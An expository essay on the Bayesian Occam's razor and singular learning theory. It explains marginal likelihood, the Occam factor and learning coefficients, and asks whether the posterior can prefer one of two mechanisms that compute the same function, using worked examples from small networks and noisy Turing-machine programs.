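# Can the Bayesian Occam's razor prefer one mechanism over another that computes the same function?

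## What is the Bayesian Occam's razor, and how does a mechanism differ from a function?

Occam's razor is the principle that one should accept the simplest explanation that fits the observations. Bayesian statistics, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities and revises them as data arrive, implies a version of this principle without assuming it separately. A flexible model can fit many possible data sets, so it has to spread its probability across them and can give only a little to the one that actually occurred. A rigid model that fits gives that data set much more. Statisticians call this effect the Bayesian Occam's razor, and one can calculate how much better a complicated model must fit before it is preferred to a simple one.

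### Averaging over the parameters

A model, in this setting, is a family of probability distributions with adjustable numbers, its parameters. A straight line through a scatter of points has two, the slope and the intercept. A neural network has its weights, sometimes billions of them. Before any data come in, a Bayesian spreads probability over the possible settings w of the parameters. This distribution is the prior, p(w). Each setting in turn gives the data D some probability, p(D | w), which statisticians call the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over parameters once the data are in:

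p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

When people say that the posterior "prefers" one region of parameter space to another, they mean only that it gives that region more probability.

The denominator p(D) is the same for every w, so anyone who just wants good parameters for a single model can ignore it. It matters as soon as there are two models to compare. Its value is

p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

which is the average of the likelihood over the prior. This is the marginal likelihood, also known as the evidence. Carl Edward Rasmussen and Zoubin Ghahramani, in *Occam's Razor* (2000), read it as the probability of generating the data set by picking parameter values at random from the model. The razor comes from taking an average here instead of a maximum. If models competed on their best fit alone, a flexible model could never lose to a special case of itself. Under an average it can lose, because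 all its badly fitting settings count too.

Choosing between models means applying Bayes' rule a second time, to the models themselves. Their odds after seeing the data equal their prior odds times the ratio of their marginal likelihoods. David MacKay's textbook chapter *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (2003) works through an example with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One theory is that each number is the previous one plus a fixed integer. If the first number and the fixed integer are each equally likely to be any integer from −50 to 50, exactly one of the 101 × 101 combinations produces the sequence, so the marginal likelihood is about 0.0001. A rival theory is that each number is cx³ + dx² + e, where x is the previous number and the coefficients are fractions. This also fits perfectly when c = −1/11, d = 9/11 and e = 23/11. But there are far more possible combinations of fractions, and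 almost none of them produce the sequence, so the marginal likelihood is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². Starting from even odds, the odds after seeing the data are about forty million to one for the arithmetic progression.

The exact figure depends on the ranges allowed for the coefficients. MacKay concedes this, but says that other reasonable ranges would still penalize the cubic, just by a different amount.

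### The Occam factor

With real-valued parameters there are no combinations to count, but a similar calculation works with widths. The physicist had set it out earlier, as MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992). Suppose a model has one parameter and the posterior has a single sharp peak. Then the integral is roughly the height of the peak times its width, and if the prior is flat over some interval this becomes

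marginal likelihood ≈ best-fit likelihood × (posterior width / prior width)

The ratio of widths is the Occam factor. It is the fraction of the parameter's original range that survives the data.

If a model's only parameter has a prior width of 10 and a posterior width of 0.1, the Occam factor is 0.01, so the model's marginal likelihood is a hundredth of its best-fit likelihood. We can picture the model as a hundred narrower submodels, of which the data have eliminated ninety-nine. Adding a second parameter with the same widths, which the data determine independently of the first, reduces the combined factor to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The larger model's best-fit likelihood must therefore be a hundred times the smaller model's for their marginal likelihoods to be equal. If it is only twenty times higher, the data favor the smaller model by five to one, and if it is five hundred times higher,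 they favor the larger model by the same ratio.

These calculations are easier in logarithms, where products become sums. The free energy, a term from physics, is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so lower is better. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so each of the two parameters adds about 4.6 to the free energy and must improve the fit enough to offset that increase.

The penalty for a parameter depends on how precisely the data constrain it relative to its prior range. A parameter that could lie anywhere in half of that range incurs a penalty of only a factor of two, and one that the data do not constrain at all incurs none. More data usually increase the penalty. In well-behaved models, the posterior width shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as much data would narrow the peak from 0.1 to 0.01 and raise the penalty for that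 parameter from a factor of 100 to a factor of 1,000.

MacKay warned that the Occam factor has "nothing to do with how computationally complex it is ...", so a program gets no penalty for being slow. The razor doesn't simply count parameters either, as Rasmussen and Ghahramani showed by fitting sums of sine and cosine waves to 24 noisy points from a step function. When they gave every frequency the same prior variance, the marginal likelihood peaked at around six frequencies and fell for larger models, as one would expect from the razor. When they changed the prior to give high frequencies much smaller amplitudes, the peak disappeared. Past a certain size, adding more waves changed neither the marginal likelihood nor the predictions, because the added waves were too small to change the curve much.

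The razor reappeared when Rasmussen and Ghahramani compared priors by how smooth a curve each one favoured. They concluded that it applies to the "complexity of functions, rather than of the machinery used to implement them". This fairly summarises the usual view, but whether it is complete depends on what one means by machinery.

### Function, mechanism and parameters

A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n could use a loop, starting at zero and adding each number in turn, or it could use the formula n(n+1)/2. For n = 100 both give 5,050, but the loop takes a hundred additions, while the formula takes one addition, one multiplication and one division.

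The function here is the map from n to the sum, and the two mechanisms are different procedures for computing it. The same mechanism can be written as different code. A programmer can rename the loop's variables, or rewrite the loop in another language, without changing the mechanism. In a neural network, the parameters take the place of the code. If two neurons in the same layer swap places along with all their connections, the list of weights changes, but the network still computes the same function by the same mechanism.

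Two programs compute the same function if they give the same output for every input, but there is no such definition of "the same mechanism". In *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argued that no precise equivalence relation between programs captures the intuitive idea. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A modern version repeatedly takes remainders, while Euclid's own text is closer to repeated subtraction. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two. The difference disappears on a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) with numbers written as tally marks, because the natural way to find a remainder there is to subtract repeatedly.

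The same difficulty has come up with neural networks. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reported that small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces, where 8 + 6 = 2) learned two different algorithms. It also reported that networks switched sharply from one to the other as the experimenters varied their width and the strength of their attention, the component that combines information from different positions in the input. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues disputed this in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They grouped together all the neurons that take part in one learned representation, studied the shape that each group traces out, and compared hundreds of networks. At that level, they found that the different designs used the same algorithm. A claim that the posterior favours one mechanism over another therefore needs to state its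 level of description, because otherwise there may be no fact about whether there were two mechanisms.

### Agreement on the training inputs and agreement everywhere

Machine learning adds another complication, because a network learns from a limited range of inputs. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, which measures how badly its outputs match the correct ones. A common choice of loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct output, averaged over the examples. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) note in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that this form covers several standard losses, including squared error. Multiplying this average loss by the number of examples gives minus the logarithm of the likelihood, which connects training to Bayes' rule. The population loss is the average over the whole distribution that the examples come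 from, instead of over one sample.

The training inputs are those with positive probability under that distribution, and all other inputs are out-of-distribution. Suppose the training inputs for the summing program are n from 1 to 100. A third program could store the hundred correct answers in a table and return 0 for any other input. It would match the loop on every training input, but at n = 101 it would return 0, while the loop would return 5,151.

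The loop and the formula agree at 101 and at every other positive whole number, but they can differ on other inputs. For n = −3, a typical loop adds nothing and returns 0, while the formula gives (−3 × −2)/2 = 3. A claim that they agree on "all inputs" therefore has to state which kind of inputs it covers.

Two mechanisms that agree on every input the training distribution can produce have exactly the same loss on any data set drawn from it, so more such data will never separate them by fit. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) call this underspecification, meaning that many settings of a network's weights fit the training data equally well, and some of them solve the problem in different ways and so behave differently on other inputs. They therefore consider standard testing insufficient to establish that a widely deployed system is safe.

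If the posterior favours the loop over the table, it also favours 5,151 over 0 as the answer for n = 101, so the preference affects the output. The formula and the loop give the same answer for every positive whole number n, so no test of their outputs on those inputs could reveal a preference between them. Arguments that a preference between mechanisms matters for behaviour therefore require mechanisms that agree on the training inputs but not on all inputs.

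### Regular and singular models

MacKay's form of the Occam factor needs a posterior peak with a definite width in every direction. Regular models have such a peak once there is enough data. A model is regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite, which means roughly that any tiny change to the parameters produces a detectable change in the predictions. For example, fitting a straight line y = ax + b to noisy points is regular as long as the inputs are not all the same. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates around one pair of values for a and b and approaches a Gaussian, whose width in each direction is determined by the curvature of the loss.

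A model that fails either condition is singular. The simplest example is y = abx, where a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6 give the same line, as do infinitely many other pairs. Neural networks are singular for a similar reason, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, gives the standard illustration in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Doubling the weights into such a neuron and halving the weights out of it does not change the network's output. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) reports that in standard feedforward ReLU networks the Fisher information matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights, and *The Loss Kernel* (2025) describes networks of virtually any architecture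 as singular. The posterior does not narrow along a flat direction like this as data accumulate, so the Gaussian formula breaks down. MacKay handled models with several equivalent peaks by multiplying by the number of peaks, which accounts for swapped neurons but not for a continuous line of equivalent settings. In that case, a quantity called the local learning coefficient takes the role that the number of parameters has in regular models.

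As Murfet tells Filan, rescaling a ReLU neuron is a rather dull example of a flat direction, because nearly every setting of the weights allows it. The interesting flat directions exist around only some solutions, because different solutions do the task in different ways.

### Can the razor rank mechanisms?

In most applications of the razor, the hypotheses being compared make different predictions. The arithmetic progression continues with 15 and the cubic with −19.9. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) give a recent example in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, where the competing hypotheses also make different predictions. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on random sequences of symbols. In some sequences each symbol depended only on the one before it, and in others on the previous three. A three-symbol rule can imitate any one-symbol rule, so a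 sequence of the simpler kind is compatible with both. Given such a sequence, the trained networks predicted the next symbol from the previous one alone, which Deora and colleagues explain as a Bayesian trade-off between fit and complexity.

Work that starts from the parameters often ends up comparing functions as well. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes research on how often randomly chosen weights produce each function. The frequencies vary by orders of magnitude, and simple functions are far more common. But this count pools all the weight settings that produce the same function, so it would include the loop and the formula in one total and wouldn't show any difference between them.

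Bayes' rule doesn't require the pooling. The posterior is a distribution over parameters, so we can compare how much of it lies near the settings that implement the loop with how much lies near those that implement the formula. The best-fit likelihood is the same for both. The remaining term measures how precisely the parameters must be set. This depends on how much the outputs change when the parameters change slightly, which could well differ between two mechanisms. Murfet and Troiani (2025) concluded in *Programs as Singularities* that it can differ, and that the posterior can therefore distinguish such programs. The question is whether the razor, usually stated as a way to rank models by their predictions, can also rank different ways of computing the same prediction.

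## How does the posterior penalise complexity when many parameters give the same function?

In a singular model the posterior may have no single width to put into MacKay's Occam factor, so the more general calculation uses volume. This volume is the amount of the prior that lies on parameters that fit almost as well as the best ones, and it shrinks as the allowed gap in fit narrows. The rate of shrinkage is the learning coefficient, λ, which sets the main part of the penalty.

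### From widths to volumes

L(w) is the population loss at parameters w, and w₀ is a choice of parameters with the lowest achievable loss. The excess loss K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) is zero at the best parameters and positive everywhere else. For a small tolerance ε, V(ε) is the prior probability that K(w) ≤ ε. Under a flat prior, V(ε) is the fraction of the total parameter volume where K(w) ≤ ε.

Suppose there is one parameter, w, between −1 and 1, and the excess loss is w². The parameters within a tolerance ε run from −√ε to √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. If the excess loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). Both solutions fit perfectly at w = 0, but the loss is flatter around the w⁴ solution. At ε = 0.0001, its interval is 0.2 long, against 0.02 for w². Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100 makes the w² interval ten times shorter but the w⁴ interval only about three times shorter.

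Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, gives the general form. If K is analytic (equal to its own Taylor series near every point) and the prior is smooth and positive, then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number, and m is a whole number between 1 and the number of parameters d. The exponent λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. The volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks more slowly when λ is smaller.

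The multiplicity m can exceed 1 only when there are at least two parameters. Suppose the true slope is zero in the model y = abx from the previous section. The best settings are then a = 0 with any b, or b = 0 with any a, which form two lines crossing at the origin. The excess loss is proportional to a²b². Within the square from −1 to 1, the area where a²b² ≤ ε is 4√ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The exponent λ is 1/2, the same as for the single-parameter loss w², and the extra logarithm makes m = 2. At ε = 0.0001 this area is about 0.22, compared with about 0.0003 for an ordinary bowl a² + b². If the true slope were 6, the best settings near a = 2, b = 3 would form a smooth curve with no crossing, so λ would still be 1/2 but m would be 1.

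Sumio Watanabe's *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) describes a systematic way to find both numbers, based on a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. By that theorem, there are always new coordinates u in which K is locally a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) × u₂^(2k₂) and so on. Changing to these coordinates also stretches volume by a factor that behaves like u₁^(h₁) × u₂^(h₂) and so on. Each coordinate that appears in K then gives a number, (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest of these is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it.

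The examples w⁴ and a²b² need no change of coordinates, so every h is zero. For w⁴, k = 2 and λ = 1/4. For a²b², both coordinates give 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The bowl a² + b² needs the substitution a = u and b = uv, which turns it into u²(1 + v²), so k = 1. The substitution stretches area by |u|, so h = 1 and λ = 1. This calculation is manageable for two or three parameters, but nobody can carry it out for a large network.

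### The free energy formula

The step from volume to marginal likelihood is short, at least as a rough argument. On average, the likelihood of n observations at parameters w is the best likelihood times e^(−nK(w)). That factor is close to 1 where K(w) is well below 1/n and close to 0 where it is well above. The integral over all parameters is therefore roughly the best likelihood times V(1/n). Setting ε = 1/n in the volume formula and taking minus the logarithm gives

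F = nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + lower-order terms

F is the free energy, n is the number of observations, and L is the average loss of the best parameters on those observations, so nL measures misfit. The main penalty is λ log n. The log log n term slightly reduces the penalty for crossings like the one in the abx example. Everything else, including the constant c and the random fluctuations between samples, stays bounded as n grows.

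Watanabe proved the formula for independent samples from a fixed distribution, assuming an analytic loss and a condition that keeps the variance of the log-likelihood ratio in proportion to its mean. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) describes the extension to dependent samples as still an open problem.

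In a regular model the excess loss is a bowl in all d directions. The parameters within tolerance ε fill an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). That gives λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula becomes

F = nL + (d/2) log n + lower-order terms

The part that grows with n is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians have used since 1978 to compare models by counting their parameters. Each parameter adds half of log n to the penalty, or about 6.9 when n is a million. This agrees with MacKay's calculation, in which the posterior width of each parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

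In a singular model λ is usually below d/2. A parameter that has no effect on the predictions adds nothing to λ, whereas the BIC would add 1/2 for it. The parameter in the w⁴ example does affect the predictions but adds only 1/4, so λ is not simply half the number of parameters in use.

The learning coefficient λ also depends on the function being fitted. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, gives the example of a single-neuron network, y = b(ax)^r, where r is a whole number of at least 2. λ is 1/2 if the true function is any nonzero function the network can compute, and 1/(2r) if it is zero. So we can't say how complex a network is, in this sense, without knowing the data.

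### Choosing between regions of one model

The same expansion holds when the integral covers only the neighbourhood of one solution instead of the whole parameter space, but with that neighbourhood's own loss, λ and m. This λ is the local learning coefficient. The λ of the whole model is the smallest local coefficient among the solutions with the lowest loss.

Watanabe divides the parameter space into a finite number of regions and writes the marginal likelihood as the sum of their contributions. Each region's posterior probability is proportional to e^(−F), where F is its own free energy. The odds of region A against region B are therefore

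odds of A to B ≈ C × e^(−n(L_A − L_B)) × n^(λ_B − λ_A) × (log n)^(m_A − m_B)

where C collects the terms that stay bounded. The regions compete just as separate models would, although they belong to a single model, and so this is called internal model selection.

If the mechanisms in A and B give the same outputs on every training input, their losses are equal, so the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio of posterior probabilities depends only on the other factors.

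If A has excess loss w⁴ and B has excess loss w², the odds in favour of A grow as n^(1/4). With the same flat prior for both, C is about 1.02, so the odds are about 3 to 1 at n = 100, 10 to 1 at n = 10,000 and 32 to 1 at n = 1,000,000. This preference grows slowly, and reaching 100 to 1 takes about a hundred million observations. The odds grow much faster when the gap in λ is larger. With a gap of 5, they grow as n⁵, which is ten billion at n = 100.

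When the losses differ, even slightly, which solution has the lower free energy depends on the number of data points, n. Suppose a simple solution's loss is 0.001 higher than an accurate one's, but its λ is 5 lower. The extra loss adds 0.001n to its free energy, and the lower λ subtracts 5 log n.

| Observations | Cost of extra loss | Saving from lower λ | Favoured solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
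| 1,000 | 1 | 34.5 | simple |
| 10,000 | 10 | 46.1 | simple |
| 54,500 | 54.5 | 54.5 | neither |
| 100,000 | 100 | 57.6 | accurate |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 69.1 | accurate |

These are differences in logarithms, so the odds are extreme on either side of the switch. They are about e³⁶ to 1 for the simple solution at 10,000 observations and about e⁴² to 1 for the accurate one at 100,000. The loss gap in a particular sample will differ somewhat from its average of 0.001, which moves the switching point up or down.

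The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the penalty grows only with log n. With enough data, the penalty can therefore decide only between solutions whose losses are equal or nearly equal. For a λ gap of 5, the largest loss gap it can overcome is 5 log n / n, which is about 0.00007 at a million observations and 0.0000001 at a billion. Two mechanisms that agree on all training inputs have exactly the same loss, so the preference between them persists however much data there is.

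With less data, the penalty can favour a wrong solution. Murfet and Troiani note that at small to moderate n, a program with a low λ that makes mistakes on some inputs can have more posterior probability than a correct program. Watanabe says the posterior jumps from one region to another as the sample grows, and argues that this makes it hard to tell whether learning is going wrong. Watanabe does not expect the jumps to be over in practice, because even a huge data set is far from infinite for a deep network.

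All of this describes the exact posterior. Whether networks trained by gradient descent show the same preferences is a separate, empirical matter.

### What λ leaves out

The exponent λ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates that has a smooth inverse, such as measuring a weight in different units. This is reassuring, because we could learn little about mechanisms from a preference that depended on the units.

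This invariance can fail if the prior does not carry over to the new parameters. Suppose a new network replaces some weight w with the cube of a trainable parameter v, so that an excess loss of w² becomes v⁶. If the prior carries over, it puts less probability near v = 0, which exactly compensates and leaves λ at 1/2. With a flat prior on v, a natural choice, λ drops to 1/6. The new network can represent the same functions as the old one, but the posterior penalises their complexity differently.

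Apart from cases like this, λ hardly depends on the prior, because any two prior densities that are smooth and positive around a solution give the same value. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice in regular models, is an exception because it is zero at singularities, and Watanabe reports that it raises λ to d/2 or more.

The prior's density and the steepness of the loss both affect the posterior through the constant C, even though the density does not affect λ. If the flatter solution in the first example had excess loss 10,000w⁴ instead of w⁴, its λ would still be 1/4, but its odds over the w² solution would be ten times lower at every sample size. They would be about 3 to 1 at a million observations, and below about 9,100 observations the posterior would favour the w² solution.

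In a network with many weights, such constants can be enormous. Under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, a solution in which 1,000 weights equal 0.5 has a prior density e¹²⁵ times lower than one in which those weights are close to zero. If the first solution's λ is 5 lower, this favours it by a factor of only e⁶⁹ at a million observations, and it would take about 70 billion observations to offset the lower prior density.

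The multiplicity m can also matter. At a million observations log n is about 14, so one extra unit of m multiplies the odds by about 14, which is comparable to the factor of 32 from a λ gap of 1/4. Murfet and Troiani expect some of these lower-order terms to play a significant role for programs, and call λ a starting point for the theory.

Ignoring the constants is riskiest when comparing mechanisms with identical outputs, which is the comparison that matters most here. In the table above, an extra factor of 150 in favour of the simple solution would only move the switch from 54,500 observations to about 60,000. When the outputs are identical and the gap in λ is small, the same factor could decide the outcome at any realistic sample size.

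### Is λ a description length?

The Bayesian penalty depends on λ, which is not the same as program length. Using fewer parameters does help reduce the penalty, but in one setting the penalty also favours programs that can recover from errors while running. Murfet (2024), in *Simple versus Short*, says it is therefore incomplete to explain the penalty as a preference for short descriptions, as people often do.

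The principle of minimum description length nevertheless provides a precise link. A sender who wants to transmit a data set in as few bits as possible first describes a hypothesis, then encodes the data using the probabilities that the hypothesis gives. A more detailed hypothesis takes more bits to describe but shortens the rest of the message. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses this trade-off to explain why neural networks tend to learn simple functions.

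Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extended the principle to singular models. Their sender and receiver share a network architecture and agree on a finite list of hypotheses, spaced so that every distribution the network can produce is within ε of one on the list. A hypothesis gets a short code if a large volume of parameters produces it to within ε. The best choice of ε is proportional to 1/n, because a finer list would draw distinctions that n observations cannot support. With this choice, the message exceeds the length of an ideal code, one built from the true distribution, by

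λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded term

which is the penalty in the free energy formula.

The volume in this code includes every parameter setting that produces nearly the same distribution, wherever it lies in parameter space. If two mechanisms compute the same function, the sender never has to specify which one is meant. The code measures the description length of a function relative to an architecture, so it cannot rank the two mechanisms.

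Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument for a single solution, based on how coarsely one can round its weights. Keeping the excess loss below ε takes about (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε) bits for each of the d weights, where λ is now the local coefficient. For ε = 0.001, a regular solution, with λ = d/2, needs about 5 bits per weight, while a solution with λ = d/10 needs about 1.

One test of this idea used Pythia, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints from throughout training, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. It compared each checkpoint's estimated local learning coefficient with how coarsely the weights could be rounded before the loss rose by 0.5. Checkpoints with higher estimates generally needed finer rounding. The relationship was nearly linear over a large part of training (R² = 0.98), though the fits leave out some checkpoints. I think this is good evidence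 that the estimates track something real about compressibility. It is weaker evidence for the formula itself, because the formula concerns vanishingly small tolerances and a rise of 0.5 is not small.

Another kind of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object on some fixed universal computer. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, does Bayesian inference over all programs and favours the short ones. *From SLT to AIT*, a post from the AI company Goodfire, connects this theory to singular learning theory through padding. Suppose all programs must be 30 bits long and are equally likely. A program that needs only 10 bits can end in any 20 bits, so it has about a million versions, while one that needs 20 bits has about a thousand. The uniform prior therefore favours the shorter program by about a thousand to one, even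 though it has no explicit preference for short programs. The unused bits play the same role as flat directions in a network, because changing them doesn't change the function.

The post uses this parallel to derive an error bound for Bayesian learning with neural networks that does not require independent samples. The bound compares the learner with any reference setting of the network's weights. The learner's total expected error, in bits, is at most the reference's total error, plus a small tolerance for each prediction, plus the number of bits needed to specify the reference. That number is the base-2 logarithm of the prior's total volume divided by the volume of settings that match the reference to within the tolerance. If one setting in 1,024 matches, specifying the reference takes 10 bits.

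The bound holds even if the type of input changes halfway through, say from outdoor photographs to indoor ones, but it assumes that the learner keeps updating on correct labels. After such a change, the learner may still make several serious mistakes before it settles on the right solution, and a network whose weights are frozen after training can't adjust in this way.

The volume in this bound also differs from the one that defines λ. *From SLT to AIT* explains that λ comes from settings that are close to optimal on average over the training distribution, whereas the bound counts only settings that stay close to the reference on every possible input. Fewer settings pass this stricter test, so a coefficient defined by it would presumably be at least as large as λ. For example, the lookup table from the previous section gives correct sums up to 100 and zeros beyond. Changes to what it does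 at 101 don't raise the training loss, so they count as flat directions for λ but not under the stricter test.

λ differs from program length in two other ways. A program's length is a fixed number of bits, while λ multiplies log n, because real-valued weights need more precision as data accumulate. Program length also depends only weakly on the choice of universal computer, since one computer can simulate another by adding a fixed number of bits to the program. It is unclear whether a universal computer and a neural network can replace each other in the same way. The post conjectures that a computer can replace a network, but considers the reverse likely false for arbitrary architectures, and its author could not prove the reverse even for transformers that write out their reasoning step by step. For now, a low λ does not guarantee a short program.

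### Which coefficients mathematicians have computed

Exact learning coefficients are known for a fair number of models, most of them small or unusually well structured. Watanabe's list includes mixture models, matrix factorisation, Boltzmann machines, hidden Markov models and several kinds of neural network. Miki Aoyagi found the coefficients for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear neurons, and for three-layer networks with ReLU neurons.

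Results from 2026 widen this range. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues produced what they believe is the first algorithm that computes λ exactly for any polynomial in two variables. They applied it to small networks that reuse weights in every layer and found that λ can fall as layers are added, so a deeper network is not always more complex in this sense. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derived upper bounds on λ that cover smooth activation functions such as swish, which is close to those in many modern networks. For networks with one input, the bounds match the known exact values, but with two or more inputs they are sometimes too high.

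Graziani studied networks whose neurons raise their input to a power, and showed that degeneracy in the set of computable functions need not lower λ. Let d be the number of parameters minus the number of directions that only rescale neurons. At some points where the set of computable functions crosses itself, λ is d/2, the same as at a typical point. λ is lower at solutions where small changes in the parameters have, to first order, fewer than d independent effects on the function. If there are r independent effects, λ at that solution is at most (d + r)/4.

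To prove that the posterior favours mechanism A over mechanism B, one has to show that A's coefficient is below some number and B's is above it. Upper bounds like these can establish only the first part, and lower bounds are scarcer. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that no exact values are available for large transformers, so any ranking of the mechanisms inside them has to rely on estimates.

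## Can the posterior prefer one program over another with the same outputs?

A model with three parameters is enough to show that it can. Its output is

f(x₁, x₂) = a(b·x₁ + c·x₂)

The weights b and c combine the two inputs, and a acts as a gate that scales the result. Suppose the true function is zero, so the observed outputs are pure noise. The model matches this function exactly, giving zero for every possible input, when the gate is shut (a = 0) and the weights are not both zero. In that case it computes a combination of the inputs and multiplies it by zero. The model also matches the function exactly when both weights are zero (b = c = 0) and the gate is open (a ≠ 0), because the gate then receives only zero.

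If the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, and the noise is Gaussian with variance one, the excess loss is ½a²(b² + c²). Near the gate-shut solution (a = 0, b = 1, c = 0), b² + c² stays close to 1, so the loss behaves like ½a², which curves in only one direction, and λ = 1/2. Near the weights-zero solution (a = 1, b = c = 0), the loss behaves like ½(b² + c²), which curves in two directions, so λ = 1. Murfet tells Filan that in simple cases like these, λ is half the number of squares in the local formula for the loss.

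The two solutions have equal loss, so by the free energy formula the posterior odds in favour of the shut gate grow as the square root of n. If the prior is flat and we compare two cubes of side 1, one centred on each solution, the odds are about 0.31 × √n, or 3 to 1 at 100 observations, 31 to 1 at 10,000 and 310 to 1 at a million. These figures use the average loss and ignore the noise in a particular sample.

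The gap is wider when there are more inputs. With ten inputs and ten weights, the weights-zero solution has λ = 5, because all ten weights must be close to zero. Shutting the gate still takes only one precise setting, so its λ remains 1/2 and the odds in its favor grow as n^4.5.

The preference depends on the target being zero. If the true function were 2x₁, every solution would need ab = 2 and c = 0. These solutions form a smooth curve with λ = 1 everywhere, so the leading term of the free energy would not favour any of them.

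The example settles the question taken literally, since the two solutions agree on all inputs and have provably different coefficients. It is less clear whether they are different mechanisms. The two families of solutions meet where a, b and c are all zero, so one can move continuously from one family to the other without changing the output. Computer programs are a better test, because people have firmer intuitions about when two programs work differently.

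### How a program becomes a point in a continuous space

Changing one symbol of an ordinary program gives a different program, with nothing in between, so the program has no neighbourhood whose volume λ could measure. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, solved this problem by allowing uncertainty about each symbol. They point out that a physical memory never holds a perfect symbol. A stored 0 is a large collection of slightly different physical states, and the hardware moves rapidly among them.

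Their programs are Turing machines. Each follows a table with a row for every combination of current state and symbol under the head. The row gives the symbol to write, the next state, and whether the head moves left, moves right or stays. A universal Turing machine takes such a table as data and runs it. In a noisy code, each entry in the table is a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. The next state, for example, might be "accept" with probability 0.99 and "reject" with probability 0.01. Ordinary programs are the corners of the space of noisy codes, where every entry is certain.

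The space has many dimensions even for tiny machines. With three symbols and two states, the table has six rows. Each row needs five free numbers (two for the symbol to write, one for the next state and two for the direction), so the space has 30 dimensions.

Each time the universal machine looks up an entry, it draws a new value from that entry's distribution, so the same entry can be right on one lookup and wrong on the next. Running a noisy code on an input for a fixed number of steps therefore gives a probability for each final state. The noisy codes thus form a statistical model, and Bayes' rule gives a posterior over them from examples of inputs and their correct final states.

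*Programs as Singularities*, in its September 2026 version, works out what the loss looks like around a correct program. Murfet and Troiani replace the excess loss with a simpler function,

H(w) = the average over inputs x of (the probability of a wrong output on x)²

Near a correct program, H is within constant factors of the excess loss, so the two have the same λ. This holds only if the model always assigns a tiny probability to a wrong label, even when the program's output is certain.

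To expand H, they record which lookups went wrong and how. They call this record an error syndrome, a term from the theory of error-correcting codes. Each kind of misreading, such as reading "reject" where a particular row has "accept", has an influence function g(x). This is the number of lookups at which that misreading, with no other error, would make the output on input x wrong. If the misreading is harmless on x, g(x) = 0.

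Now let each kind of misreading k have a small probability w_k. Two errors in the same run are much rarer than one, so the probability of a wrong output on x is approximately the sum of w_k × g_k(x) over all kinds k. Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives H to second order. The Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives and describes the curvature, therefore has the entries

∂²H / ∂w_i ∂w_j = 2 × the average over x of g_i(x) × g_j(x)

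The curvature at a program thus depends on which misreadings cause errors on the same inputs. A misreading that is harmless on its own contributes nothing to the Hessian. Several misreadings with proportional influence functions also create flat directions, because to second order a decrease in one can offset an increase in another.

Murfet and Troiani derive all this from linear logic, a formal system that tracks how often a proof uses each assumption. Thomas Ehrhard and Laurent Regnier had defined a derivative for such systems. To compute it, one replaces each use of an input, one at a time, and adds up the results. Higher derivatives correspond to several errors at once, and Murfet and Troiani give a formula for every coefficient in the Taylor series of H. They concede that one could present the theory without logic, by listing the routes from each table entry to the output.

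### Separate branches and error correction

Suppose a program sorts its inputs into two types and handles each type in a separate branch, with its own rows of the table. A misreading in one branch's rows cannot affect inputs of the other type. So for two misreadings from different branches, at least one of the influence functions is zero on each input, and the average of their product is zero. The Hessian therefore has a block for each branch, and the entries that pair one branch with the other are all zero. The rows that do the sorting form a third block, and the entries that pair it with either branch can be nonzero.

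Program structure clearly shows up in the geometry here, but that does not by itself make the posterior prefer one program over another. The free energy formula uses only λ and the multiplicity from this geometry, and neither has to change when the Hessian's entries outside the blocks become zero. For example, the losses u² + v² and u² + uv + v² both have λ = 1, although u and v interact only in the second. A program's separate branches could therefore be easy to see in the Hessian but barely affect the posterior odds.

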